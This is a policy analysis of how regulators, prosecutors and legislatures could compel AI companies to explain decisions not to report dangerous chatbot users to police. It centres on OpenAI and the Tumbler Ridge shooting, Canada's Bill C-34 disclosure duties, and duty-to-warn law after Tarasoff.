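In Britain, Ofcom can issue information notices under section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023. A company that ignores one can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in some cases prosecuted. In January 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images, Ofcom gave X four days to explain how it was protecting British users. It then opened a formal investigation.

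Ofcom said it could not investigate the standalone version of Grok over those images because of how the Act treated chatbots. At the time, the Act did not cover a chatbot that let people interact only with the chatbot itself, did not search multiple websites and did not generate pornography. ChatGPT searches the web, so Ofcom can probably ask OpenAI about its search function, but OpenAI could dispute whether the power extends to private conversations that involve no search.

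### Parliamentary committees

A committee of Canada's House of Commons can "send for persons, papers and records" even if it doesn't suspect a breach of the law. It could ask OpenAI about a single decision or a whole policy. Its hearings are normally public, so voters could hear the answers without waiting for a regulator's summary.

Canadian parliamentary committees have trouble compelling foreign executives to attend. In 2019, the Commons ethics committee summoned Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, who sent other employees instead. The committee then voted for a summons that would apply if either entered Canada. The House has more power over people in the country. In 2024, it called Kristian Firth, a government contractor who had failed to answer a committee's questions, to its chamber for a public reprimand. The House can also jail people for contempt but last did so in 1913.

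A parliamentary committee might get a fuller answer than ministers did, because Canadian parliamentary privilege generally prevents anyone from using a witness's testimony against them in court. This protection would reduce the legal risk of explaining what happened in June 2025. However, families have sued OpenAI in California, and it is unclear whether an American judge would exclude testimony that anyone could watch online.

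| Power | Legal basis | Questions about escalation or crises | Deadline | Penalty for refusal | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC study | FTC Act, section 6(b) | Detection of harm, action on rule-breaking messages, employees' concerns | 45 days | Court enforcement and a small daily fine | Apparently no report |
| eSafety notice | Online Safety Act 2021, section 56(2) | Responses to self-harm, staffing, reports of child abuse material | Set by eSafety | Up to A$825,000 a day | Public summary; changes by providers |
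| Florida subpoena | Criminal investigation | Policies on threats and police reports, with dates of changes | Not announced | Contempt of court | Lawsuit; policies apparently not public |
| Canadian privacy investigation | PIPEDA, section 12.1 | None; it concerned training data | Set by the commissioner | Up to C$100,000 for obstruction | Public findings; quarterly reports |
| Ofcom notice | Online Safety Act 2023, section 100 | None in the Grok case, which concerned images | Set by Ofcom | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | Formal investigation of X |
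| Commons committee summons | House standing orders | None in the Facebook case | Set by the committee | Contempt of Parliament | Facebook's leaders did not attend |

### Why an order may not produce an explanation

A large penalty has little effect if the regulator can't collect it. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its information requests, but 4chan had already sued in an American court, arguing that Ofcom had no authority over it. Australia has had more success. Its regulator, eSafety, fined X A$610,500 for failing to answer a notice properly. X then argued in the Federal Court that it didn't have to respond on behalf of Twitter, which it had absorbed, and lost.

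Large companies with Australian customers and revenue have reason to obey such a ruling, but small ones can withdraw from the country, as Chub AI did. Some Australians may still get around a block based on location. Before Chub AI withdrew, it showed Australians a message suggesting that they use a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to see restricted companions.

American authorities can reach OpenAI most easily because it is based in the US, but they mainly protect Americans. For example, the FTC's definition of a user can exclude a foreign victim's case even when the agency's inquiry covers the company and the kind of decision involved.

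Regulators also promise to keep some answers secret. Under its order, the FTC will report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form and will give a company ten days' notice before disclosing a submission marked confidential. eSafety withheld some details, including information that could affect public safety. Secrecy may be justified for the phrases that trigger a flag, but an attacker would gain little from knowing how many cases a company reviewed or how many people reviewed them.

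Users' privacy is a separate problem, because a regulator may need to read a conversation to judge whether a company handled it well. The FTC's order excludes information that American communications-privacy law prohibits companies from disclosing. It cites the Stored Communications Act, among other provisions, but in the dispute over the Tumbler Ridge logs, OpenAI failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts reach the same conclusion, companies will have less reason to withhold conversations from the FTC, though the agency will still have to protect the people who wrote them.

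Even a complete answer can describe a policy without showing whether the company followed it. eSafety did no technical tests to verify what providers had told it. It reported that Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm, but elsewhere quoted Chai's claim that a special model answered such messages with "resources and de-escalation". Chai's model may have offered advice that eSafety didn't count as support, or the claim may have been wrong. A sample of conversations would have resolved this.

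Sometimes a company doesn't have the information a regulator asks for. eSafety asked providers for the error rate of each detection tool they used. Chub AI had no figures, Nomi had stopped recording some of them, and Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI said its methods didn't translate into a single error rate. A regulator that can compel a company to hand over its measurements may need another power to make it take them.

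A government body that obtains a company's answer may never publish it. The FTC can gather sworn answers from seven companies without issuing a report, and Florida can use OpenAI's policies to build a case without showing them to anyone outside the case. Unpublished answers may still improve safety if they lead to enforcement, but other governments can't learn from them.

### Seven questions about a decision not to refer

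Suppose an investigator wants to reconstruct why OpenAI did not refer the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. The order should ask for records made at the time, since people who know about the killings may remember their reasoning differently. It would need to cover seven things:

1. **Provide the referral criteria, reviewer instructions and training materials in force on the day of the ban, and every later version with its start date.** Florida's subpoenas demanded almost exactly this. The FTC could too, and eSafety could ask about the policy as it applies to Australians.

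2. **State when software flagged the account, under which categories, and whether there were earlier flags that nobody reviewed.** A prosecutor could compel this as evidence about a particular crime. The FTC could obtain similar information about American users through questions like item 15.

3. **Provide everything the reviewers saw, including the chatbot's replies, and list anything else they checked about the user.** Investigators with a warrant have the clearest route to the conversations. A Canadian privacy commissioner can also compel records containing personal information, but only for an investigation under privacy law.

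4. **Identify everyone who took part, what each person recommended and who made the final decision.** A prosecutor could demand the internal messages. A parliamentary committee could question the participants if it could get them to attend, and the FTC could obtain written objections by asking about employees' concerns, as it did in item 17.

5. **Provide the reasons recorded at the time, and state which part of the criteria the case failed to meet.** A subpoena or a committee's demand for papers could cover this record. If company lawyers gave advice on the case, OpenAI might claim legal privilege over part of it.

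6. **State what the company did to find the user's other accounts, and whether anyone reconsidered the case when the criteria changed.** The FTC can ask how a company generally enforces its bans. A prosecutor or committee would be better placed to ask about this user.

7. **For the six months before and after the decision, state how many cases investigators studied and how many they referred, and provide anonymised records of 50 randomly chosen cases that they did not refer.** This suits a regulator's study. A prosecutor might struggle to justify demanding records about 50 people with no connection to the crime.

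The fourth and fifth answers would show whether the old threshold prevented a referral or managers overruled reviewers who thought the account met it.

The seventh answer would show whether the decision was unusual. If investigators saw hundreds of similar conversations that month and nearly all of those users were harmless, the decision might have been reasonable given what they knew, despite its terrible outcome. The sample has to be random because a company that picks its own examples can leave out its worst decisions.

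None of the foreign bodies is well placed to ask all seven questions about this case. The FTC designed its order around American users, Florida's prosecutors would need a connection to their state, and eSafety's job is to protect Australians. The RCMP can seek evidence through the courts, but it is investigating a crime and has no obvious reason to publish a review of OpenAI's policy. Canada's proposed Digital Safety Commission would be better suited, but it does not exist yet.

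A Commons committee could ask all seven questions now. If OpenAI opens the Canadian office it has discussed with British Columbia, the committee would have an employee in Canada to summon, although that person may know little about a decision made in another country.

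## What would Canada's Bill C-34 make companies disclose?

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would require an AI company to tell a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, how it decides whether to contact the police about a dangerous user and how often it does so. The company would also have to publish part of this information. The bill would not require it to tell the police about a dangerous user.

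The bill mainly concerns social media, and debate has been dominated by its proposed ban on accounts for children under 16, but it would also be among the first Canadian statutes to place direct safety duties on chatbot operators, according to the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). Cabinet would set the user threshold for these duties and could also apply them to a smaller chatbot that poses a significant risk of harm. The bill covers only chatbots capable of simulating a sustained human-like relationship, but University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist argues in *Everything All At Once* that these would include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

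### What a company would file

Each company would submit a digital safety plan for each of its chatbots. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* describes these plans as transparency reports on how companies have met their obligations. Most of a plan would cover the chatbot's own behaviour, such as the risk that it encourages suicide or poses as a doctor. Two paragraphs of section 58(1) concern the police:

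- Paragraph (f) asks for the "criteria and processes, if any" that the company applies when it decides whether to notify the RCMP or another police force.
- Paragraph (g) asks for the number of notifications, the name of each force that the company notified, and the circumstances in which it notified each one.

Both paragraphs concern content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The risk doesn't have to be imminent, so a company would have to describe how it handles a wider range of cases than OpenAI's current test covers. Neither paragraph covers threats of suicide, because the danger must be to someone else.

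The company would also have to publish an edited version of its plan. Section 58(5) would prohibit it from publishing any information about the circumstances of a notification. It would also have to remove anything else about a notification that could prejudice a criminal investigation, including one that hasn't begun. Section 58(6) would let the company leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial or technical information. Neither version of the plan could include personal information.

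Suppose an invented company, Maple Chat, notifies the police 40 times between January and March. The Commission would decide by regulation what period a plan covers, so assume that it has chosen a quarter. Maple Chat's entry might look like this:

| Item | What Maple Chat files with the Commission | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and processes | "We notify the police when messages show a credible risk that a user will kill or seriously injure someone within 30 days. The user need not name a target or a weapon. Two investigators decide, and a director can overrule them." | The same text, unless Maple Chat treats it as confidential technical information |
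| Number of notifications | 40 | 40 |
| Police forces | RCMP, Ontario Provincial Police, Toronto Police Service and the force of one small town | The first three; Maple Chat removes the small town's force because naming it could warn a suspect |
| Circumstances | RCMP: 15 threats against partners or relatives and 9 against schools. Ontario Provincial Police: 9 threats against partners. Toronto: 6 threats against co-workers. Small town: a banned user returned with a second account and described attacking a clinic. | Nothing |

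The public would learn more from such a plan than from OpenAI's October announcement of "over 200" referrals, including the threshold for a referral, who applies it and who can overrule a reviewer. If OpenAI had published one in early 2025, Canadians could have criticised the company's requirement of "credible and imminent planning" before the shooting. Later plans would also show whether a company had raised its threshold again.

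### What the plan would leave out

Almost nobody outside the company, the police and the Commission would see the circumstances of a notification. The Commission could give accredited researchers access to the data behind a plan, but section 61 prohibits companies from showing them the circumstances. Section 119 keeps the same information out of the Commission's reports.

The bill bans companies from publishing the circumstances of a notification even when doing so could not harm an investigation. Maple Chat could not publish that nine of its 40 notifications concerned schools, although no suspect would learn anything useful from it. There is good reason to hide details that might warn a suspect, but the bill separately prohibits companies from publishing anything about a notification that could prejudice an investigation. Parliament could limit the ban to circumstances that might prejudice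 an investigation if published.

More seriously, section 58 covers only cases that ended in a notification. If Maple Chat's investigators studied 900 cases and notified the police about 40, neither paragraph would require the company to disclose the other 860. OpenAI's October figure has the same gap. Even the confidential version of a plan would not have included OpenAI's June 2025 decision not to refer the Tumbler Ridge account. Section 58(1)(n) lets the Commission add items by regulation, so it could require companies to report how many cases they studied, but it doesn't have to.

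Canadians might also learn little about Canada from the count. The bill doesn't limit the count to notifications sent to Canadian police forces or clearly require a separate number for each force. A company could report 200 notifications worldwide and list both the RCMP and the FBI as recipients. The Commission might be able to work out the Canadian share from the circumstances, but the public could not.

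Companies would also have to report the people and money they devote to their duties under the bill, but they could leave out the employees who review threats, because notifying the police is not one of those duties. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, obtained staffing figures by asking for them directly.

Because paragraph (f) includes the words "if any", a company without criteria could write "none" and its entry would be complete. It could also write something as vague as the good-faith clause in Anthropic's privacy policy. The Commission can order a company to comply with the bill, but it couldn't order one to adopt criteria, because the bill doesn't require them. Disclosing detailed criteria would open a company to criticism and may give a plaintiff's lawyer a standard to hold it to.

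Fear of embarrassment may prevent the worst outcome. After Tumbler Ridge, a large company would probably not want to publish the word "none", and journalists would notice if it did. That pressure would work less well on a small, little-known company.

### The regulator's advice on calling the police

Under section 17, the Commission must issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP, what information it should send and how. The Commission must first consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner. If it rejects one of the Privacy Commissioner's recommendations, it must tell the Privacy Commissioner why.

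The guidelines could solve some practical problems with little effort. OpenAI would not have needed to ask a premier's aide how to reach the RCMP if a public document had listed a contact. They could also recommend that companies send the chatbot's replies along with the user's messages, which OpenAI allegedly failed to do in the Brazilian case.

Companies could ignore the guidelines, however. Section 83 allows fines for conduct including breaches of the Act, the regulations and the Commission's orders, but it doesn't mention guidelines. Maple Chat could adopt a stricter threshold than the Commission recommends without explaining why. Premier Eby had asked Ottawa for a national minimum, but section 17 would only produce a recommendation.

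Without creating a duty to report, Parliament could strengthen section 17 by requiring each company to state in its plan where its criteria differ from the guidelines and why. This is the "comply or explain" approach used in company law. The Commission could perhaps do the same by regulation, using its power to add items to the plan. Even without such a rule, a court might treat the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company would do.

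### Interrupting a dangerous conversation

Section 51 imposes a firmer duty when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and lets the user talk to a human.

Geist calls section 51 the direct legislative answer to Tumbler Ridge, but it might not have applied to much of what the attacker wrote. Her chats reportedly contained long fantasies about mass killing, and a company could argue that a fantasy does not express an intention. If section 51 had applied, ChatGPT would have had to offer her a crisis service, but OpenAI would not have had to tell anyone about her. Interrupting the chat could help someone who is undecided or in distress, but a person set on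 killing can close the chat.

Software has to recognise what a user has expressed before it can interrupt the conversation. But under section 12, nothing in the bill requires a company to search its service proactively for harmful content. A company might cite that section in its defence if its chatbot failed to recognise that a user was suicidal.

That defence would be weak. The bill defines "harmful content" as seven categories, such as content that incites violence and intimate images shared without consent. Someone who privately tells a chatbot that he wants to die has not clearly produced content in any of these categories, so section 12 may not apply. The chatbot also has to process each message to answer it, so it can respond to a crisis during the conversation without anyone searching old chats.

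But on this reading, a company could comply with section 51 by using a chatbot that offers a crisis line and sends nothing to a human reviewer. Slower classifiers and searches of stored logs would remain optional, and a company that dropped them would have fewer flagged conversations, fewer notifications and a shorter entry in its plan.

Section 52 could change this, because it requires companies to take any further measures that the Commission sets by regulation for the same kinds of crisis. These might include human review, or contact with a person the user named in advance. A broad reading of section 52 might even let the Commission order companies to notify the police. A court could reject that reading, because the bill elsewhere requires the government to study whether companies should have to do this, which suggests that Parliament intends to decide the matter itself.

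The privacy safeguards are also the wrong way round, because they are stricter for guidelines, which companies can ignore, than for binding regulations. The Commission must consult the Privacy Commissioner before it issues guidelines, but for regulations under section 52, the bill leaves the two bodies to consult each other to the extent they think appropriate. The Commission would still have to take privacy rights into account and publish a draft of the regulations for comment.

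### What the Commission could investigate and punish

The Commission could summon witnesses, take evidence under oath and demand documents with the authority of a superior court, unlike the ministers who questioned OpenAI in February. Its inspectors could require anyone to hand over relevant information without a warrant, but they would need a warrant or consent to enter a building.

These powers exist to check whether companies comply with the bill. A company has no duty to notify the police, so it could argue that the powers don't cover its decisions not to. The Commission's best response would be that it needs the records to check whether the company's plan is accurate. If Maple Chat's plan states that two investigators decide each case, an inspector could ask for a sample of cases, including ones the company did not refer to the police, and see who decided them.

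This argument doesn't apply to Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI made its decision before there was any plan to check. Cabinet could ask the Commission for a hearing or report on any matter within the Commission's mandate, but the bill doesn't clearly let the Commission compel evidence for such an inquiry.

Employees could also bring problems to the Commission and ask it to keep their identities confidential. That could matter in a case like OpenAI's, in which some employees reportedly wanted to call the police. However, the bill doesn't prohibit punishing employees who come forward. It also lets them report only certain subjects, such as the measures a company takes to comply with its duties. A refusal to call the police might not qualify.

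Records could be missing by the time an inspector asks for them. Section 41 would require a social media company that removes content inciting violence to preserve it for a year, but the bill has no equivalent rule for chatbots. Companies would have to keep records needed to determine whether they comply with the law, but it is unclear whether these include a banned user's chats. The Commission could settle this by regulation.

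The bill may make companies more candid by limiting the use of their information in court. If a company designates commercial or technical information as confidential and the Commission doesn't disclose it, nobody can use it as evidence in most judicial proceedings. Users' chats with the chatbot can receive the same protection if the company has promised to keep them confidential. The Commission could still disclose either kind of information in the public interest. These rules might reassure a company that fears lawsuits in Canada, but a Canadian statute may not bind the California court where families have sued OpenAI.

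The maximum penalty for a violation is C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with annual revenue of C$20 billion, that is C$600 million. Each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. A company that disobeys an order or misleads the Commission could instead face prosecution and a fine of up to C$20 million or 5% of revenue. It can avoid liability by proving that it took due care.

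Geist points out that the government has roughly halved the penalties from the 6% and 8% maximums it proposed in Bill C-63, an earlier online harms bill that died before the 2025 election. He suspects the government may be trying to avoid a trade dispute with the United States. Even the reduced penalties are large enough to make most companies file a plan and tell the truth in it. But the Commission could not fine a company for deciding not to call the police.

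### The case for disclosure instead of compulsory reporting

Geist supports this design. In March, he argued in the Globe and Mail that a law requiring companies to report users' private conversations to the police would undermine privacy and encourage corporate surveillance. He thought the government should make companies disclose their reporting policies instead, and in June he wrote that the bill does so.

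The argument is that if the law punishes a company only for failing to report someone, the company's safe choice in a doubtful case is to report him. Disclosure puts less pressure on companies to report, because they can still decide that a user is harmless without breaking the law. Parliament would also learn how many cases companies review and what their thresholds are. Legislators don't know this now, so they would have to guess what a duty to report would do.

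But disclosure works only if someone can act on it. A person choosing a chatbot is unlikely to compare referral thresholds, and the people most at risk from a violent user may never use the product, so pressure on companies would have to come from the Commission, journalists and politicians. Australia's experience is somewhat encouraging, since several chatbot providers changed their products around the time eSafety questioned them. But eSafety chose its own questions and made them precise, whereas section 58 lets a company with no criteria write "none".

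Under the bill, disclosure is a first step. Section 128 requires the responsible minister to start a review within three years of the section taking effect, and another every five years after that. The review must examine how companies notify the police and, after consultation with the RCMP, analyse how well their measures work. It must also recommend whether to impose a duty to report. Geist calls this a five-year review, but the first one must start sooner.

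The minister may struggle to judge whether companies report dangerous content reliably, because section 58 doesn't collect information about the dangerous content they did not report. A rise from 40 notifications to 80 could mean that Maple Chat had become better at finding dangerous people or that it had begun reporting harmless ones. The Commission could prepare for the review by requiring companies to report how many cases they studied and, where the police tell them, what happened to the cases they referred.

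### The surveillance objection

Some critics think the bill already goes too far. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal advocacy group, wants Parliament to reject it. In a report for the group, Nigel Hannaford (2026) argues that software cannot find every dangerous conversation without scanning all of them. He expects Canadians to avoid subjects such as extremism, crime and mental health if they think a company may pass their words to the police. He also warns that the police could receive private messages they would normally need a judge's permission to obtain.

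Hannaford is right that section 51 requires some form of automated monitoring of every conversation. Under that section, the chatbot must direct the user to a crisis service, but the company doesn't have to send the conversation to anyone. He is therefore wrong to write that companies must refer conversations to crisis services, and to wonder whether those services might include the RCMP. OpenAI was scanning chats and reporting some users to the police before the government introduced the bill, so rejecting it would not end either practice.

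The Justice Centre makes a better argument in the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. It predicts that companies will interpret section 58 as encouragement to tell the police about sensitive chats. This could happen even though the section only requires disclosure. After an attack, a company that had disclosed no police notifications would look negligent, while one that had disclosed 500 would look careful, even if 490 of those users were harmless, because the plan has no entry for false alarms. The bill also doesn't require companies to tell users about these notifications, so a user who was wrongly reported might never find out.

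The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) has a similar worry about the bill as a whole. Its executive director, Howard Sapers, said the obligations are so broad that companies "will be tempted to over-comply" in ways that harm privacy and free expression. The wording of the chatbot rules supports his concern. The bill does not require social media companies to take measures against harmful content that unreasonably or disproportionately limit expression, but the equivalent duties for chatbots contain no such exception.

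Matt Hatfield, executive director of the Canadian digital rights group OpenMedia, asked the committee studying the bill to make companies assess how their safety measures affect users' privacy and expression, according to Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC*. If that requirement covered notifications, Maple Chat would have to consider how they affect the people it reports, as well as the people it might protect.

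The constitutional question is whether a notification counts as a search by the state. Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable searches. Hannaford cites a 1990 Supreme Court ruling, *R. v. Duarte*, for the principle that the government can't avoid this protection by getting information through an intermediary. A company that reports a user under its own policy is not obviously acting for the government. The argument that it is would be stronger if the company followed a public body's guidelines, written after consulting the RCMP, on when to send private messages to the police.

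The government published its constitutional assessment on 19 October, more than four months after introducing the bill. The assessment, the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), acknowledges that the measures engage freedom of expression, liberty, protection against unreasonable searches, the rights of people charged with offences, and equality. It explains that a law authorising a search must not intrude on privacy more than is reasonably necessary. It notes that such assessments are not legal opinions on whether a bill is constitutional.

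Geist (2026) finds in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill* that most of the statement repeats the one for Bill C-63, and that the new analysis concerns the age ban and age checks. The chatbot rules are also new in Bill C-34. If his description is complete, the government has not published a detailed defence of sections 17, 51 and 58.

### Loopholes, delay and the bill's progress

Two days after the government introduced the bill, Maria Cheng of Reuters reported that academics doubted it would work. Evan Light, who studies technology and privacy at the University of Toronto, was shocked at how underdeveloped the bill was and said people could get around its restrictions with a VPN. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology researcher at the University of Ottawa, warned that the rules could push children to smaller, riskier services that would be virtually impossible for Canada to block.

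VPNs are a bigger problem for age limits than for disclosure, because a company must file its plan regardless of where its users appear to be. A VPN could still hide that a dangerous user is in Canada, which might delay a report to the right police force. Small services are a more serious loophole. A violent user whom ChatGPT has banned could move to a chatbot with too few users for the law to cover, and cabinet might not learn of the chatbot's risks until something had gone wrong.

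The bill also leaves 50 key decisions for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the Commission, according to Geist's 1 December testimony, published as *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026). For chatbots, these include how many users a service must have before the law applies to it, how often it must file a plan and what further steps it must take in a crisis. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effectiveness depends on such details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

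Some delay is reasonable because the Commission should talk to the police and the Privacy Commissioner before it recommends a referral threshold, and companies may need new crisis measures as chatbots change. But Parliament could probably decide now that companies must file a plan at least once a year and count the cases they chose not to refer.

Officials told reporters in June that the bill could take a year to pass and that setting up the regulator could take another 18 months. On that timetable, the Commission would open around the end of 2028, almost three years after the shooting. If section 128 took effect then, the first review might not start until 2031, and Parliament might not get a recommendation on a duty to report until 2032 or later. Cabinet could shorten the wait by bringing parts of the law into force earlier. The bill also lets a single chairperson exercise all the Commission's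 powers until at least two other members take office. This could speed up the guidelines, but OpenMedia wants a full quorum before the Commission can act.

According to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026), the bill went to the House of Commons heritage committee after several days of debate in October, and the committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. The media-policy blogger howardalaw (2026) reports in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* that by 5 December, one day of public testimony remained and the committee expected to consider amendments in the new year. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, said he was open to amendments. His party has a majority, so it can decide which ones pass.

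Most of the proposals concern social media. Geist wants to remove the age ban, and Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary wants to delay it until the Commission can review companies' plans. She would also require those plans to cover addictive design, recommendation systems, content moderation and interactive safeguards. Miller is interested in extending the bill to gaming platforms such as Roblox.

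The clearest demand about chatbots came from outside the committee. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer science professor in British Columbia, said in June that Ottawa must go further to address sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, according to rdnewsnow's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026). A chatbot that agrees with a violent user is dangerous, but a rule against sycophancy would not change what companies disclose about their referrals to police. None of these proposals would remove the words "if any", make the guidelines binding or require companies to count the cases they chose not to refer.

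## Are AI companies legally obliged to tell the police about a dangerous user?

AI companies in the United States and Canada generally have no legal obligation to tell the police about a dangerous user. Privacy law in both countries allows a company to report a user in an emergency but does not require it to. The European Union requires some online services to report threats to life, but it is unsettled whether chatbots are among them. Families from Tumbler Ridge and the government of British Columbia are now asking a California court to find that OpenAI had a duty to warn. In negligence law, this is a duty to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom someone else threatens. Their main precedent is a 1976 case about a psychotherapist.

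### Laws that permit a report and laws that require one

In both countries, someone who learns of another person's planned crime usually has no duty to report it. Legislatures have made exceptions for particular people and harms, such as teachers who suspect child abuse. Four laws matter most for a chatbot company:

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Must the company search for cases? | Does it cover a chatbot? |
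|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8): **permits** disclosure | A good-faith belief that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | An American government body | No | Disputed, but if it doesn't, its ban on disclosure doesn't apply either |
| Canada's PIPEDA, section 7(3)(d) and (e): **permits** disclosure | Reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime, including one about to happen; or an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security | A government institution for a crime; anyone who needs the information in an emergency | No | Yes, if the company handles Canadians' personal information commercially |
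| 18 U.S.C. 2258A: **requires** a report | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material or certain other sexual crimes against children | The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | No | Companies file reports, but the definitions are the disputed ones in the Stored Communications Act |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18: **requires** a report | Awareness of information that raises a suspicion of a past, present or likely crime threatening someone's life or safety | Police or judicial authorities in the member state concerned; if that is unclear, those in the company's own member state, or Europol | No | Only if it counts as a hosting service |

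The Stored Communications Act generally prohibits email and cloud companies from disclosing what their users write, but section 2702(b)(8) makes an exception for some voluntary disclosures. The Act also governs what the government, including the police, can compel companies to disclose, as Lawfare explains.

Lawyers disagree about whether the US Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. The Act applies to services that let people send and receive communications and to services that store or process data for the public. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that companies such as OpenAI probably fall within it. Stanford CIS (2026) examined a warrant application in which the US government treated ChatGPT's prompts and answers as stored communications but did not make clear which kind of service it thought OpenAI provided. In the dispute over the Tumbler Ridge logs, the judge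 found only that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies.

OpenAI can report an emergency to American police whether or not the Act covers ChatGPT, because the Act's ban on disclosure has an exception for emergencies. But the exception is for reports to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as an American one, so it doesn't clearly let OpenAI send a conversation straight to the RCMP. This may be why OpenAI sent the Brazilian suspect's records to the FBI, which passed them on. The company might also argue that users consented to such disclosures when they accepted its privacy policy.

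PIPEDA gives a company two ways to disclose a user's information. If it discloses because of an emergency, it must inform the user in writing without delay. If it reports a suspected crime to a government institution on its own initiative, it doesn't have to tell the user, so a company worried about provoking someone would probably prefer this route. Neither route clearly covers a user who has disturbing fantasies but no apparent plan, so PIPEDA limits how far a company can lower its referral threshold in Canada.

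American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material. A company with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to do so can be fined up to $850,000 the first time. Companies have no equivalent federal duty to report other violence, such as a user's plan to murder a neighbour, even if a reviewer finds the plan in the same account as an abuse image.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a general duty to report. Suppose a user in Lyon tells a chatbot that he will shoot his colleagues next spring, and a reviewer believes him. OpenAI might not refer him to the police under its own test, because the danger isn't imminent. But Article 18 requires only a suspicion that a crime is likely, so a company it covers would have to inform the French authorities promptly.

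It is less clear whether Article 18 covers a chatbot. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. ChatGPT saves conversations and uploaded files so that users can return to them, which looks like hosting, but OpenAI could argue that storage is a minor part of a service that mainly generates answers. It is also unclear what counts as awareness. A company could claim not to know about a conversation that its software has flagged but no employee has read.

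### What the court decided in *Tarasoff*

Without a statute, American plaintiffs have to rely on negligence law. The leading case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, thinking Poddar should be confined. Officers detained him briefly, found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. Her parents sued the university, its therapists and the police.

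The California Supreme Court started from the traditional rule that nobody has to control another person's behaviour or warn those he might hurt. The rule has an exception for defendants who have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. The court decided that treating a patient creates such a relationship, even if the therapist has never met the victim. A therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must therefore use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The court accepted that confidentiality is important to therapy but ruled that it must give way when disclosure is necessary to prevent danger to others.

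The police had also known about the threat, but the court held that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. This weakens the argument that OpenAI had a duty simply because it knew something alarming. Under *Tarasoff*, the duty comes from a special relationship, and the defendant's knowledge determines when they must act on it.

California turned the principle into a statute in 1985, according to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) by Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University. Therapists there can now meet their duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 that only permit them to, and four that recognise no such duty.

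### Is OpenAI enough like a therapist?

Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, argues that OpenAI is legally obliged to tell the police about dangerous users. In a court filing on 29 October, he said that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the attacker (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law.

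OpenAI is plainly right about the licence, but California courts have also recognised special relationships outside therapy. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. But that case concerned a university's relationship with the victim. OpenAI had no relationship with the pupils in Tumbler Ridge, so the plaintiffs need a court to find a special relationship between the company and the attacker.

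There are good arguments for and against treating OpenAI like a therapist. People tell ChatGPT things they tell nobody else, and OpenAI keeps a searchable record. But OpenAI doesn't examine or treat users, and most of them use ChatGPT for ordinary tasks. A therapist can also seek to have a dangerous patient confined, whereas OpenAI can only close an account and contact someone else. Once it closes the account, it loses most of its limited control over the user.

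Lior doesn't think the analogy between AI companies and therapists has to be exact. She argues that confidentiality is a weaker objection for AI companies because they don't have therapists' strict professional duty to keep secrets. This is persuasive as a description of American law, but less persuasive as a case for expanding disclosure, because it justifies weakening users' privacy on the grounds that it is already weak. The argument also applies less well to Canada, where PIPEDA already restricts what a company may disclose.

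In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, an essay for The Conversation, Lior suggests a narrow duty to report that would begin only after software has flagged a user's behaviour and people have reviewed it. The company wouldn't have to look for dangerous users, but it couldn't ignore those its employees had identified. Tumbler Ridge is a relatively easy case under this rule, because OpenAI's software flagged the account and employees read the conversations.

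In the lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas's suicide, his father alleges that Google flagged Jonathan's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. Lior presents the case as a possible breach of a duty to protect, but the narrow version of the duty she describes would never have begun if no employee looked at the flags. Under that version, a company could reduce its liability by reviewing fewer conversations.

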